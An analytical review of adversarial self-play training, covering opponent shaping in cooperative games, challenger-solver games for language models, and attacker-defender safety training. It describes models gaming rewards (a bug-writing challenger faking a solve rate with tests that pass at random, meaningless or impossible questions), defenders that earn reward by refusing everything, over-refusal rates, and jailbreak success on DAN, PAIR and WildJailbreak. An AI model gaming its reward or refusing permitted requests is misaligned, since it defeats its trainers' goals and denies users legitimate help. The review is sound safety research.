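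With neural networks, the algorithm must estimate these derivatives from sampled episodes. The usual policy-gradient loss gives a correct first derivative but omits how the manipulator's actions affected the adversary's update. Lauffer and colleagues use a loss called Loaded DiCE, which keeps this dependence when differentiated more than once. Steering another agent's learning in this way is called opponent shaping, and the researchers believe they are the first to use it in adversarial training.

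Looking further ahead also makes learning more stable. In the matrix game, enough lookahead steps made the players converge to the even mix instead of cycling around it. In rock-paper-scissors, the players kept switching moves with a short lookahead and converged when it was longer than about eight steps. That game is zero-sum, so the constraint has no effect on it and the improvement came from the learning rule alone. RPG therefore changes both the objective and the learning rule, and comparisons with plain adversarial training do not separate their effects.

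The last component, partner-play regularisation, is needed because the adversary trains with the manipulator but then plays with the protagonist, whose behaviour it may never have encountered. A manipulator could exploit this by making the adversary's training so unusual that the adversary fails with anyone else. To prevent this, the adversary also trains on some episodes with the protagonist, where it still maximises its own return. These episodes have a small weight ε, which was 0.15 in the coin-collecting game STORM, 0.1 in Overcooked and Hanabi, and 0 in the matrix games. If ε is too large, the manipulator loses its influence over the adversary.

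### Diversity without sabotage

The main test of sabotage applied RPG to adversarial diversity, which trains agents to score well with themselves and badly with one another. The new version, AD-RPG, gives each agent its own manipulator and trains all the agents at the same time. The table gives average returns in Cramped Room, a small Overcooked kitchen.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
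| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| AD-RPG | 240 | 240 |

In cross-play, the first two methods' agents stood in front of the plate dispenser, so their low scores are not good evidence of incompatible conventions. AD-RPG's agents cooperated fully, which Lauffer and colleagues take as a sign that this kitchen has very little room for different conventions.

One of their own experiments casts doubt on that explanation. They trained an ordinary self-play agent in the same kitchen, froze it, and used RPG to search for a partner the agent would do badly with. The agent had learned to move around its partner clockwise. The search found a partner that moved counterclockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way, and the return dropped from 240 to 4.6. An earlier version of the paper by Lauffer and colleagues reports that the search succeeded in only two of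 five runs, with returns of 4.6 and 15.1.

If the counterclockwise cook could also earn 240 with a suitable partner, the kitchen would have two incompatible conventions. AD-RPG subtracts a quarter of the cross-play return from the self-play return, so a clockwise and a counterclockwise agent would each score about 239 on its objective, but the agents it found score 240 − 60 = 180. Either AD-RPG missed a much better solution, or the counterclockwise cook was not fully competent with any partner. Partner-play may have contributed to this result, since it rewards the agents for cooperating. The researchers do not report the counterclockwise cook's score with its manipulator, which would help decide between these explanations.

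AD-RPG found different conventions in STORM. After about 10,000 episodes, the manipulators had led one agent to prefer red coins and the other green. When these agents met, they first collected different colours, then responded to the mismatch by collecting a matching coin for part of the reward. CoMeDi reduced the cross-play return to zero.

To check whether this was deliberate sabotage, the researchers added a square that penalized both agents by 0.1 for every step that either stood on it. CoMeDi's agents learned to stand on it in cross-play, and their return became strongly negative. AD-RPG's agents avoided the square with every partner.

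### Why confusion about the partner is not enough

CoMeDi tries to prevent sabotage by making the agent unsure whether it is in self-play or cross-play. Lauffer and colleagues use the following game to show that an agent can sabotage without knowing which it is in. Both players receive the number in the cell.

| | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 0.9 | 1 |

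The natural way to form two different teams is to pair A with C and B with F. Each team earns 1, and swapping partners gives 0. The sabotage strategy pairs A with D and B with E. Each team earns only 0.9, but swapping partners gives −1. If λ is the weight adversarial diversity puts on low cross-play returns, the first pairing scores 1 and the second scores 0.9 + λ, so sabotage scores higher whenever λ is above 0.1.

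The game has a single move and nothing to observe, so hiding the partner's identity makes no difference. CoMeDi's mixed-play also becomes self-play in a one-move game, so it adds weight to the self-play return. That prevents the sabotage only if the added weight is large enough. If cross-play has a weight of 1, for example, mixed-play needs a weight of at least 9. The rationality constraint rules out the sabotage at any weight because D gives a lower payoff than C, and E a lower payoff than F, whatever the other player does.

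CoMeDi did better in a later benchmark. *JaxAHT* (2026) compares methods for training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners on two foraging tasks, two Overcooked kitchens (including Cramped Room) and a small version of Hanabi. The researchers tried up to 140 settings per method and task, and gave methods of the same kind equal amounts of training. CoMeDi was among the three strongest methods overall, along with ROTATE and fictitious co-play. Performance varied widely with the settings.

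This result is consistent with the finding of sabotage, because the benchmark scored protagonists that had trained with CoMeDi's agents, while Lauffer and colleagues scored the CoMeDi agents themselves. Partners that sabotage one another may still teach a protagonist something useful. The benchmark did not include RPG, so it does not show whether removing sabotage produces a better protagonist for the same amount of computation.

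### Robustness to new partners

Lauffer and colleagues tested robustness by pairing agents from separate training runs of self-play, adversarial diversity and AD-RPG. In Forced Coordination, a kitchen where one cook must pass ingredients to the other, two groups of self-play agents that differed only in their bonus for randomness could not work together at all. When AD-RPG's agents received the ingredients, they adapted to almost any way of passing onions. Lauffer and colleagues report that AD-RPG's agents also cooperated with one another better than the other methods' agents did in every kitchen tested. In simplified Hanabi with three or four colours, AD-RPG's scores were similar to or higher than those of the other methods.

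The results varied more in the version of STORM where the agents cannot see each other. An unconstrained adversary had reduced the return of all seven protagonists there to 0. The researchers also attacked them with RPG, once to minimise their return and once to maximise their regret, as PAIRED does.

| How the protagonist trained | Return at end of training | Rational attack on return | Rational attack on regret |
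|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial diversity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AD-RPG | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Minimax | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Minimax with RPG | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| PAIRED with RPG | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Adding RPG helped both minimax training and PAIRED, and PAIRED with RPG did best. With RPG, minimax training produced a protagonist that kept at least 0.72 under both rational attacks. AD-RPG was barely more robust than self-play, although it had done very well in Overcooked. In the ordinary version of STORM, its agents had coped with a mismatch by watching their partner, which was impossible in this version.

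Of the two rational attacks, the attack on regret reduced the self-play agent's return to 0.16, while the attack on return left it at 0.96. The attack on return should have been more damaging, since it searches directly for the lowest return that a rational partner can cause, but its learner failed to find the partner that the attack on regret found, which was also available to it. The attacks on the minimax protagonist with RPG were even weaker than the adversary it had trained with, since its return rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and 0.88. So 0.72 is only an upper limit on that protagonist's worst-case return, and a better attack might lower it. The two most robust protagonists had also trained against the same kinds of adversary that tested them.

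### When sabotage is a best response

A small change to the matrix game defeats the constraint. Suppose the protagonist has a third row, Z, that always ruins the game:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **Z** | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The adversary gets −1 against a partner who plays Z, whatever it does. Every column, including E, is therefore a best response to Z, so the constraint no longer excludes anything. An adversary that minimises the return will choose E, and the protagonist is back in the original game, where no policy scores better than any other. This happens whenever a partner could play Z, even if the protagonist never does.

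Many cooperative games contain such a policy. Trying to block the plate dispenser is a best response to a partner who already blocks it, since the team earns 0 either way. Likewise, collecting no coins in STORM is a best response to a partner who collects none. The constraint, read literally, therefore allows the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

In games with several moves, the constraint also does not limit what the adversary does in situations that never arise with its partner, because a best response only has to earn the highest return with one particular partner. Wang and colleagues' example of a robot cook that stops for good when someone comes too close satisfies the constraint, because the robot can be a best response to a partner who keeps its distance. A handshake can also satisfy it, since putting a plate in an odd place is rational if the partner refuses to cook until it sees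 the plate there.

Lauffer and colleagues do not discuss either case. Their matrix games have no row like Z, and they acknowledge that RPG is not guaranteed to converge to truly rational strategies. Yet RPG's agents did not block the dispenser in Overcooked, although the constraint would have allowed it. The algorithm seems to prevent some behavior that the constraint allows, and the calculation for the matrix game suggests why.

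Let z be the probability that the manipulator plays Z. The adversary's gradient step, adjusted so that its probabilities still add up to 1, now changes the probability of E by

−η(1 − z).

A manipulator that always plays Z can stop the adversary from unlearning E, but it can never make the adversary play E more. The manipulator has an incentive to play Z, because any other choice raises the protagonist's return while the adversary still uses E. The outcome depends on whether the adversary abandons E before the manipulator learns to play Z. The earlier version of the paper mentions that badly chosen settings could make a manipulator collapse and earn very little reward. A manipulator that had learned to play Z would look like this, although collapse could have other causes.

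Partner-play makes this outcome less likely. The protagonist has no reason to play Z, so practising with the protagonist always gives the adversary a reason to avoid E. With a weight of ε on this practice, the probability of E falls by at least ηε per step even if the manipulator only plays Z. Partner-play also trains the adversary to cooperate in the situations that actually arise with the protagonist, which helps with the robot that stops and with handshakes. It was introduced to deal with unfamiliar partners, but it may account for much of the protection against sabotage. Overcooked runs with ε set to zero would show how much, but the paper reports none.

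A stricter constraint could rule out E directly, for example by requiring a best response to a partner that gives every action some positive probability. Any chance of meeting A or B makes C or D better than E. But if the partner plays Z 99.9% of the time, the difference is tiny, and an adversary that learns from noisy episodes may not detect it.

### Partners who make mistakes

The constraint can also exclude too much. Lauffer and colleagues include a cooperative game where the rational choice is obvious:

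| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

E is the best column whatever the partner does, so a rational adversary has to play it. Both rows then earn 1, and the protagonist has nothing to learn. This is a degenerate strategy by definition, and the rationality constraint created it. Without the constraint, the adversary would switch between C and D, and the protagonist could learn to mix its rows and guarantee itself 0.45.

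Which protagonist is better depends on the partners it will meet. With partners who always play E, the two do equally well. With a partner who sometimes plays D by mistake, a protagonist that happened to settle on A earns nothing from those mistakes. People learning a new kitchen misplace plates and walk the wrong way, and a cook trained only with rational partners may never have had to recover from such mistakes.

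Some evidence suggests that unskilled partners are useful in training. Fictitious co-play, one of the three strongest methods in *JaxAHT*, draws its partners from self-play agents saved at different stages of training, so some of them are still unskilled. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) deliberately produces imperfect partners. It penalises some states of the game, trains a team to avoid them, and then uses members of that team as partners in the original game. If the penalised states lay along one side of a kitchen, for instance, the partner would learn to take the long way round. It would be competent and consistent, but it might not be a best response to any partner in the original game.

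Even an adversary that trains only for its own score may fall short of a best response. *JaxAHT* trained a separate policy for each test partner to estimate the best possible return with that partner. Agents trained with many different partners sometimes scored higher than these policies, probably because some partners are hard to learn from when they are the only partner. RPG's adversaries also train mainly with a single manipulator, so they may have the same difficulty.

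### Cost, and a simpler alternative

Differentiating through another agent's learning takes a lot of computation. In the experiments of Lauffer and colleagues, adversarial diversity took about twice as long as self-play because it trains twice as many agents, and adding the manipulators tripled that, to about six times as long as self-play. The overhead grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents and does not depend on the size of the game. The derivative estimates are also noisy, so the method needs large batches of episodes. The researchers avoided PPO because its clipping of large updates might interfere with the second derivatives.

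All their games were small. Hanabi had three or four colours instead of five, the agents had no memory of earlier moves, and most of the networks had two layers of 64 units. Every run fitted on a single graphics card and took at most a day. None of the tests involved human partners.

Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, propose a cheaper limit. They cite RPG among adversarial methods that they describe as often unstable and too conservative. Their adversary does not have to be rational, but it pays a penalty for behaving differently from the protagonist's current partner. If ν is the partner's policy, the protagonist maximises

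min over p of [ R(μ, p) + KL(p, ν)/τ ],

where p is the adversary's policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much p differs from ν, and it is infinite if p uses an action that ν never uses. A small τ keeps the adversary close to the partner, and a large τ approaches the ordinary worst case. The method, SRPO, needs no second derivatives and works with PPO.

In the matrix game, if the partner never plays E, the adversary never does either, with or without row Z. But this protection weakens if the partner occasionally plays E. Suppose the partner plays E 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between C and D, while the protagonist plays A and B equally often. The adversary then plays E about 4% of the time at τ = 1, and almost always at τ = 10. The designer therefore has to choose τ to suit the size of the returns.

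Qu and colleagues tested SRPO in an Overcooked-like grid where each agent was penalized individually for every move it made. In all 30 runs of ordinary PPO training, one agent learned to stand back and let its partner do the work. When two agents that had both learned to stand back were paired, they failed. With SRPO, both agents contributed, because an adversary could punish an agent for relying on its partner by making the partner stop. The researchers also trained small language models to debate school mathematics problems in pairs. When models from different teams were paired, both ended with the right answer 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points more often after SRPO than after ordinary training.

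The SRPO paper compares its method only with ordinary training and fictitious co-play, so it does not show whether SRPO is more stable or less conservative than RPG. The two methods also search for different weaknesses. If the current partner always moves clockwise, the penalty discourages SRPO's adversary from moving counterclockwise. RPG's manipulator can lead its adversary to a convention that no current partner uses, which is how RPG found the counterclockwise cook.

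## Adversarial games between language models

An adversary that writes text has far more options than one that pushes a robot or places walls. It can ask a question with no answer, request something impossible, or write meaningless strings. Scoring is also less reliable. A simulator can measure how far a robot walked, but the judge of an essay's quality is usually another language model, which makes mistakes.

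Researchers train language models in two kinds of adversarial game. In one, a challenger writes tasks for a solver to attempt, with the aim of making the solver more capable. In the other, an attacker writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and a defender learns to respond safely. Often a single model plays both roles, with different instructions for each.

### Questions that no answer can satisfy

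*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the plain minimax objective. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writes a batch of questions as the challenger, and the same model then writes several answers to each as the solver. A separate reward model scores the answers. The training signal for each answer is its score minus V(q), the average score of the answers to question q, and the challenger's reward is −V(q).

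A meaningless question is then a degenerate strategy. Every answer to it gets a similarly low score, so the challenger's reward is high and the solver's training signal is close to zero. To discourage such questions, the method penalises both roles for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model before training. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplied by a weight β. Against a fixed solver, the challenger does best by choosing each question with probability proportional to

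π_ref(q) · exp(−V(q)/β),

where π_ref(q) is the probability that the reference model would write q. Suppose one in a million of the reference model's questions is meaningless, and that such questions lower the average score by 1. At β = 0.1 the challenger writes them about 2% of the time, and at β = 0.05 it writes them 99.8% of the time. As in SRPO, the weight has to suit the scale of the scores.

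The penalty depends on a question's likelihood, which can be high even when the question is a fluent request for something impossible. After 1,000 training iterations, the challenger's published examples include a request for a submarine that dives to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, they include a request for a new programming language, with a working compiler, in under 1,000 characters.

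In some runs the game still degenerated into nonsense. In an example from Kuba and colleagues, the solver answered most questions in Python because the reward model they were using at the time gave such answers high scores. In response, they added a quality score, for which the reference model awards up to seven points, two for a clear question and five for an understandable, helpful answer. Both players receive this score, so the challenger's reward becomes −V(q) plus the average quality score, and the game is no longer zero-sum. The researchers report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

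The new reward gives the challenger a reason to avoid vague and unanswerable questions. However, a good answer lowers the first term and raises the second. If the two scores agreed perfectly and had the same scale, the terms would cancel, and the challenger would have no reason to look for hard questions.

On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o compares a model's answers with those of the untrained model, the quality score made little difference when training started from that untrained model. The zero-sum version won 40.1% of comparisons and the version with the quality score won 40.6%. (The untrained model wins a third of the time against itself, since ties count separately.) The gap was larger when both versions started from a model that ordinary reinforcement learning had brought to 40.9%. Zero-sum training lowered that to 40.0%, while training with the quality score raised it to 43.1%. AlpacaEval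 has 805 questions, so the first gap is about four questions and the second about 25.

### A solve rate that the challenger can fake

When a program can check the answers, the challenger's reward can depend directly on how often the solver succeeds. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one model both to insert bugs into real software and to repair them. As the challenger, the model edits a working code repository and supplies tests that the bug causes to fail. Automatic checks confirm, among other things, that the tests pass on the original code and that every edited file contributes to the bug. As the solver, the model then typically makes eight attempts at a repair. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the challenger's reward is

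- −1 if the bug fails the checks,
- −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1,
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

An unsolvable bug now costs the challenger almost as much as an invalid one. The formula seems to favour the smallest solve rate above zero, but the challenger cannot aim that finely. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all eight fail 92% of the time. For a bug that each attempt repairs with probability p, the expected reward is

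1 − 1.8 [ p + (1 − p)^8 ],

which is highest at p ≈ 0.26. Wei and colleagues put the best rate at around 0.2.

In an appendix, they show that a challenger could reach this rate without teaching the solver anything, by writing a test that passes at random 26% of the time, whatever the repair. All solvers that leave the software working then do equally well, so the strategy is degenerate except that solvers that break the software do worse. It may also do more harm than an unsolvable task, where every attempt fails and the solver's update is zero. With the random test, about two of the eight attempts succeed by luck, and training reinforces whatever they contained. A filter that looks for tasks with mixed results would favour such a test, but the exact regret on it would be zero, since no repair could do better.

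Requiring repeatable tests does not solve the problem. A test can calculate its result from the text of the submitted code, so the same code always gets the same result but different repairs pass or fail unpredictably. If the challenger cannot change the tests, it can put the erratic behaviour into the software itself and scramble the code until the solver cannot find the cause. Wei and colleagues doubt that any rule could exclude all such tricks while the challenger can write arbitrary programs.

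A challenger can also reach its preferred rate with genuine tasks, by making one kind of task longer and longer. If the solver gets each step of a task right 80% of the time, it completes a six-step task 26% of the time. Once it gets 90% of steps right, the challenger can restore almost the same rate with a thirteen-step task. The solver learns, but only about this kind of task, and the challenger has no reason to try any other. The paper calls this tunnel vision and gives the example of multiplying ever longer numbers.

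Random tests and endless chains are both correct play under this reward, so the objective is at fault, and a better challenger would find them sooner. More self-play in chess or Go brings both players closer to perfect play, which is what the designer wants, but perfect play by the challenger in this game would end the solver's progress. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend limited self-play on real code, in which the challenger works from a large, varied collection of repositories, because its reward does not produce diversity, and stays close to the strategy in its instructions. It can still learn to pass the checks and to judge difficulty roughly.

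This remedy relies on a challenger that does not optimise too well, so it may become less dependable as models improve. However, the researchers suggest that even a very capable model might not find these strategies if it does not know how its training works.

Their experiments do not test this worry. Over 150 training steps, the model's success rate rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. It stayed ahead of a model trained on human-written bug reports and tests. But the results were nearly as good when the challenger was rewarded only for passing the checks, and not for difficulty. The researchers suspect that the challenger cannot learn enough about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number. If so, it had barely begun to optimise the solve rate, let alone fake it.

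The challenger's instructions had a clearer effect. When told simply to introduce bugs, the challenger tended to make trivial one-line changes, and the solver learned least. The solver learned most when the challenger was told either to remove substantial pieces of code or to undo past changes.

### Filtering the proposed tasks

The automatic checks stayed in place in all these runs, and they may have mattered more than the reward. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by switching a filter on and off. In its main task, a small model (Qwen3-4B-Base) acts as the challenger by writing a Python program with an input, then as the solver by predicting what the program will print. The challenger's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so it is highest when the solver always fails. The filter admits a program to the training pool only if it runs and prints the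 same output on two runs.

The researchers also varied how they scored the two roles. They scored the solver either against the true output or by the share of its 16 answers that agreed with one another. They based the challenger's reward on the solver's failures, measured against either the true output or the output the challenger had claimed. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language, where every valid program returns exactly one whole number. Accuracy before training was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the small language.

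| Filter | Solver scored by | Challenger scored by | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | True output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Own claim | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | True output | Own claim | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Own claim | 0.007 | 0.18 |

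In Python, solvers learned in every run with the filter and collapsed in every run without it. Solvers scored by the true output failed because the pool filled with programs whose output varies from run to run, for instance with the order in which Python lists the items of a set. No answer to such a program is reliably right, so these are degenerate tasks. Solvers scored by agreement failed because they learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. After about 200 steps, their agreement was almost perfect and their accuracy almost zero.

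In the small language, which cannot produce ambiguous programs, solvers scored against the true output stayed near their starting level without any filter. Each score is based on 150 questions and has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so 0.58 without the filter is not clearly worse than 0.60 with it. The filter therefore seems essential only if the environment allows ill-defined tasks or the solver's reward does not depend on the true output.

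Pu and colleagues also let a fraction of the invalid programs through, using agreement for the solver and the challenger's own claims for the challenger. Accuracy in Python was 0.674 with no leak, 0.651 with a 20% leak and 0.004 with a 40% leak. In the training data, a leak of only 5% raised the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy hardly moved. A run that switched from the strict filter to a 5% leak after 150 steps scored 0.481 at step 500, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. This drop is surprisingly large, given that a 5% leak from the start hardly changed test accuracy, and it may partly reflect variation between runs.

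The paper concludes that stability depends on the filter and not on the reward. However, its reward variants differ only in where the correct answers come from. All of them reward the challenger when the solver fails and, unlike the bug-writing reward, none penalises a task that the solver never solves. The experiment therefore does not compare filtering with a reward that removes the incentive to write such tasks.

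The filter would also admit some of those tasks. A program that prints a cryptographic hash of its input runs reliably and gives the same output every time, but a language model has practically no chance of predicting that output without running the program. The filtered runs may have stayed healthy partly because the challenger did not find or exploit such programs. They did run short of new tasks late in training, when fewer than 1% of the challenger's programs entered the pool. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch in difficulty, not to the filter.

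### A reward with several parts

Open-ended tasks such as creative writing have no true output to check, so filters of this kind do not apply. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, instead combine several terms in the challenger's reward. A judge model scores each of the solver's answers between 0 and 1. If r is the average score on a task and ρ is a penalty for repetition, the challenger earns

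- max(0, 1 − r − ρ) for a task in the required format,
- −1 − ρ for any other output.

The algorithm finds ρ by grouping tasks with similar wording and multiplying the group's share of the batch by a constant. Chu and colleagues describe the resulting game as adversarial but not strictly zero-sum.

The repetition penalty should catch a template in which only the numbers change, but it may miss long chains built from differently worded steps. An impossible task in the right format can still earn the challenger nearly the full reward. A separate rule keeps most such tasks out of the solver's training by selecting only the tasks where the scores of the solver's answers vary most. If all answers to an impossible task are equally bad, the algorithm discards it. The challenger may therefore end up generating tasks that the solver never trains on.

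With Qwen3-4B-Base, the average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on benchmarks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. It was still rising after ten rounds, whereas two earlier methods peaked after two. One of them, R-Zero, had introduced the same repetition penalty and format check, so these alone do not keep scores rising.

J-Zero mainly adds a judge that keeps learning. The judge trains on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the model produced it. For example, the solver's answer should beat the challenger's, since only the solver trains to answer well. With a frozen judge, progress levelled off after about three rounds, and the final scores were 52.7 and 16.4. The main comparisons vary the judge's training but keep the challenger's reward fixed, so they do not show how much each penalty contributes.

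### A guarantee that refusal can satisfy

The minimax objective is appealing in the game between an attacker and a defender because a safe model has to withstand the worst prompt anyone might send. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) formalises this idea in a theorem. A reward model gives −1 to an unsafe response and between 0 and 1 to a safe one, and the defender maximises this reward while the attacker minimises it. The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every possible prompt is safe.

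The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the defender responds unsafely to some prompt. An attacker that always sends this prompt holds the defender's return to −1.
2. At equilibrium the attacker already does as well as it can, so the defender's return must be −1.
3. A defender that refuses everything would earn at least 0. The original defender was therefore not playing a best response, and the pair was not an equilibrium.

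The last step relies on the assumption that a bare refusal earns zero, as a safe but unhelpful response. The same assumption lets a useless defender meet the guarantee. Consider three defenders and two kinds of request:

| Defender | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | −1 | 1 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses only harmful requests | 0 | 1 |

The attacker does best by sending only harmful requests. The second and third defenders then both earn 0, and each forms an equilibrium with this attacker. The theorem holds for both because both are safe, but the objective does not favor the third, which is also useful. Minimax regret would select the third defender, because the second has a regret of 1 on harmless requests.

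The proof also treats the defender's response to each prompt as fixed, whereas language models usually sample their responses. If a safe and helpful answer to some prompt earns 1, a defender that answers it unsafely 40% of the time still averages 0.2. Doing this would lower the defender's reward on prompts that the attacker sends, but on other prompts a Nash equilibrium requires only that the attacker could not gain by switching to them. Since the defender always moves second and sees the prompt, a natural fix is to require a best response to every prompt, including those never sent, which game theorists call a subgame-perfect equilibrium. This excludes the occasional unsafe answers, but it still allows a defender that refuses everything if the reward for helpfulness is no higher than for refusal.

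In practice, Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, gives the attacker a seed request to rewrite, so the attacker cannot choose what kind of request to send. Half of the seeds are harmless. The defender gains reward for a harmless response, and more for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker receives the opposite of these amounts, plus a bonus for preserving the intent of the seed. A defender that refuses everything therefore loses reward on half of the seeds. The designers restrict the adversary so that its worst case stays useful, as designers of control tasks do when they limit the adversary's force.

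The method reduced harmful responses but did not eliminate them. For Qwen2.5-14B, the share of adversarial prompts in the WildJailbreak test that produced a harmful response fell from 74.2% to 37.2%. The share was 50.5% when the same model was trained on a fixed set of attacks, so training against an attacker that keeps learning helped. Compliance with harmless requests that look harmful fell from 99.2% to 96.9%. Some versions refused far more of these requests. Llama-3.1-8B trained without a private reasoning step before each response complied with only 52.8% of them, compared with 93.6% for the full method.

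### Swapping the attacker's rewards

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the zero-sum payoff makes the attacker's task too easy. In their game, the defender should comply with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. If the attacker makes the defender produce gibberish, the defender has done neither, so it loses and a zero-sum attacker wins. Such an attacker could spend its training on confusing the defender and never learn to disguise a harmful request.

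Their method, AdvGame, rewards the attacker for getting the wrong kind of good response. On a harmful request the attacker gains from compliance, and on a harmless one it gains from deflection. A rewritten request that changes the meaning of the original always loses to one that preserves it. With scores of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the payoffs on a harmful request are:

| Response | Defender | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
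|---|---|---|---|
| Deflects | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Complies | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum attacker is indifferent between compliance and gibberish, while the AdvGame attacker gains only from compliance.

AdvGame also changes the learner. The attacker and the defender are separate models, because Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write attacks on demand is itself unsafe. The judge compares two responses instead of scoring one, which they consider harder to exploit. The training text comes from moving averages of recent versions of the models, which makes training steadier. The next table compares the two methods. The first four rows give the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the last row gives the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered. PAIR is a method that adapts its attacks to the model.

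| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama-3.1-8B: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| Harmless requests | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |

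AdvGame was safer in seven of the eight comparisons, often by a wide margin. Over-refusal persisted, with the Llama defender refusing 30% of the harmless requests. Paulus and colleagues obtained the Llama figures for Self-RedTeam by training their own model with the published code. That model scored 72.8%, far below the 93.6% that Liu and colleagues report on the corresponding test, so this baseline may be weaker than the original.

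### The case for a zero-sum game

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their bonuses for format and for preserving intent are not part of a zero-sum payoff, but argue that these bonuses can be read as constraints on which policies the players may use. The attacker must remain able to write harmless requests, and the defender must not refuse them. The payoff is still zero-sum within these constraints, and the bonuses approximate the constraints if their weight is large enough. Liu and colleagues conclude that, under this interpretation, the theorem applies unchanged.

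However, the proof compares the defender with one that refuses everything, which the constraints don't allow. Repairing the proof requires assuming that some permitted defender is safe on every prompt, and so can tell harmful requests from harmless ones even when the attacker has disguised them. This is a much stronger assumption than that a defender can refuse.

The objection about gibberish is also weaker against Self-RedTeam's actual payoffs. Suppose both parts of the reward have a weight of 1 and the classifiers label gibberish as harmless and as not a refusal. On a harmful request, the attacker then earns 2 for a harmful answer, 0 for gibberish and −2 for a refusal, so a harmful answer is still its best outcome. On a harmless request, gibberish earns the attacker −2, the same as a helpful answer. The weakness of these payoffs is that the defender gets the full reward for a meaningless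 reply. Liu and colleagues mix ordinary conversations into training to protect the quality of the defender's answers.

A zero-sum game also keeps the minimax guarantee, whatever the opponent's goal. An AdvGame attacker has no incentive to seek prompts that produce gibberish, so the defender may rarely train on them, although its own reward would penalise any gibberish.

The experiments do not show whether the swapped rewards caused AdvGame's better results. The closest comparison to Self-RedTeam is a version of AdvGame that scores single responses and uses a similar learning algorithm. With Qwen, attacks succeeded against this version 14.9% of the time on HarmBench and 22.3% on WildJailbreak, compared with 16.8% and 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. But this version also has separate models for the two roles, so the rewards were not the only difference.

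The attacker's rewards seem to explain only part of the gap. In another run, Paulus and colleagues trained a defender against an attacker that had learned only the required output format. This attacker never received a reward for a successful attack, yet the success rates against the resulting defender were 5.1% on HarmBench and 16.6% on WildJailbreak, still far below Self-RedTeam's. Replacing the moving averages with the current models in the full method raised its rates from 4.7% and 8.5% to 19.9% and 49.5%. Most of AdvGame's advantage on these tests therefore seems to come from the learner and the judge.

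The theory in the same paper supports the same conclusion. It treats the defender as if it were told whether each request was originally harmful, so the best response to a prompt does not depend on the attacker. Under this assumption, the attacker's payoff affects only which prompts the defender trains on. A real defender receives only the prompt, so its best response to an ambiguous one depends on how often the attacker sends that prompt with harmful intent. The payoff can influence that frequency. Retraining with only the attacker's payoff changed would measure the payoff's effect.
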